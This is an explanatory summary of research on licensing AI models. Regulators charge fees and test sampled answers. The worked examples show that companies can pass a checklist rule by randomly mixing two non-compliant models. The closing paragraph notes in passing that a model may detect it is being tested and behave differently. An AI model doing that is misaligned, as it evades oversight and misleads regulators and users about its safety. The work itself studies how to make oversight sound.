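Even a well-run test gives a regulator only a sample of a model's behaviour, so some bad models pass and some good ones fail. Singh and colleagues examine when a regulator can still design a system in which companies choose to enter the market if they comply with a rule and stay out if they break it. They find that this depends on how the legislature wrote the rule.

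In their system, a company pays a fee to enter the market. It then receives a licence that limits how much it can earn, depending on how its model performs. Suppose the rule is that less than 10% of a model's answers to a set of risky questions can be harmful. The company pays a fee of €5.8 million. The regulator then checks 100 answers chosen at random and lets the company earn €100 million if at most five are harmful, and nothing otherwise.

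| Harmful answers overall | Chance of passing | Average earnings after the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | +€56 million |
| 9% | 10% | +€5 million |
| 10% | 5.8% | About zero |
| 15% | 0.2% | −€6 million |

A company that knows its model breaks the rule can expect to gain nothing by applying, so it has no reason to apply. The fee also discourages repeated attempts. A company with a 10% rate would have about a 51% chance of passing within twelve attempts, but the fee would bring the cost of those attempts to almost €70 million. The burden of proof falls on the company because the regulator never has to show that a particular model is unsafe.

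Suppose the legislature replaces the rule with a checklist. The checklist requires that fewer than 10% of a model's answers help with hacking and that fewer than 10% help with fraud. A company has two models that both break these rules.

| | Help with hacking | Help with fraud | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16% | 2% | No |
| Model B | 2% | 16% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random for each question | 9% | 9% | Yes |

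The company can comply without improving either model. Users are no safer, since 18% of the answers are harmful in all three cases.

The regulator cannot fix the checklist by adjusting what the company earns for each kind of answer. Whatever amounts it chooses, the random mixture earns the average of what A and B would earn on their own. If the mixture earns more than the fee, at least one of the two bad models does too. If the regulator sets the amounts low enough to keep out both A and B, it also keeps out an honest company whose only model has a rate of 9% on each count.

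Singh and colleagues prove that such a system exists only if no mixture of non-compliant models can satisfy the rule. The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit breaks the rule. Mathematicians call such a set a credal set. A checklist usually fails the condition, even when each item would meet it as a separate rule. A rule based on the group of users for whom a model performs worst usually fails it too, because a company can mix models that fail different groups.

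A legislature can fix the problem in this example by requiring the combined rate of all harmful answers to be below 10%. Both models then fail, at 18% each, and so does every mixture of them. But the new rule also excludes some companies that complied before, such as one with a rate of 6% for each type of harmful answer. The regulator could instead treat every possible mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant, but this would similarly exclude some honest companies.

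In one experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two image models that sorted birds into land and water species. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. One model was trained to avoid this shortcut, and its licence rose to the maximum value of 250 as evidence accumulated. The other model never recovered its fee of 15.

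The result assumes that companies know how their models perform and decide rationally based on average profit. A developer with a rate of 9% might reasonably refuse to pay €5.8 million for a 10% chance of a licence, even though it would make money on average. The regulator also needs answers that represent ordinary use, and it won't get them if a model detects that it is being tested. Finally, most of what the company can earn from the model has to depend on the licence. Alder's in-house model is valuable for the research it does, so Alder could use it without ever applying for a licence.
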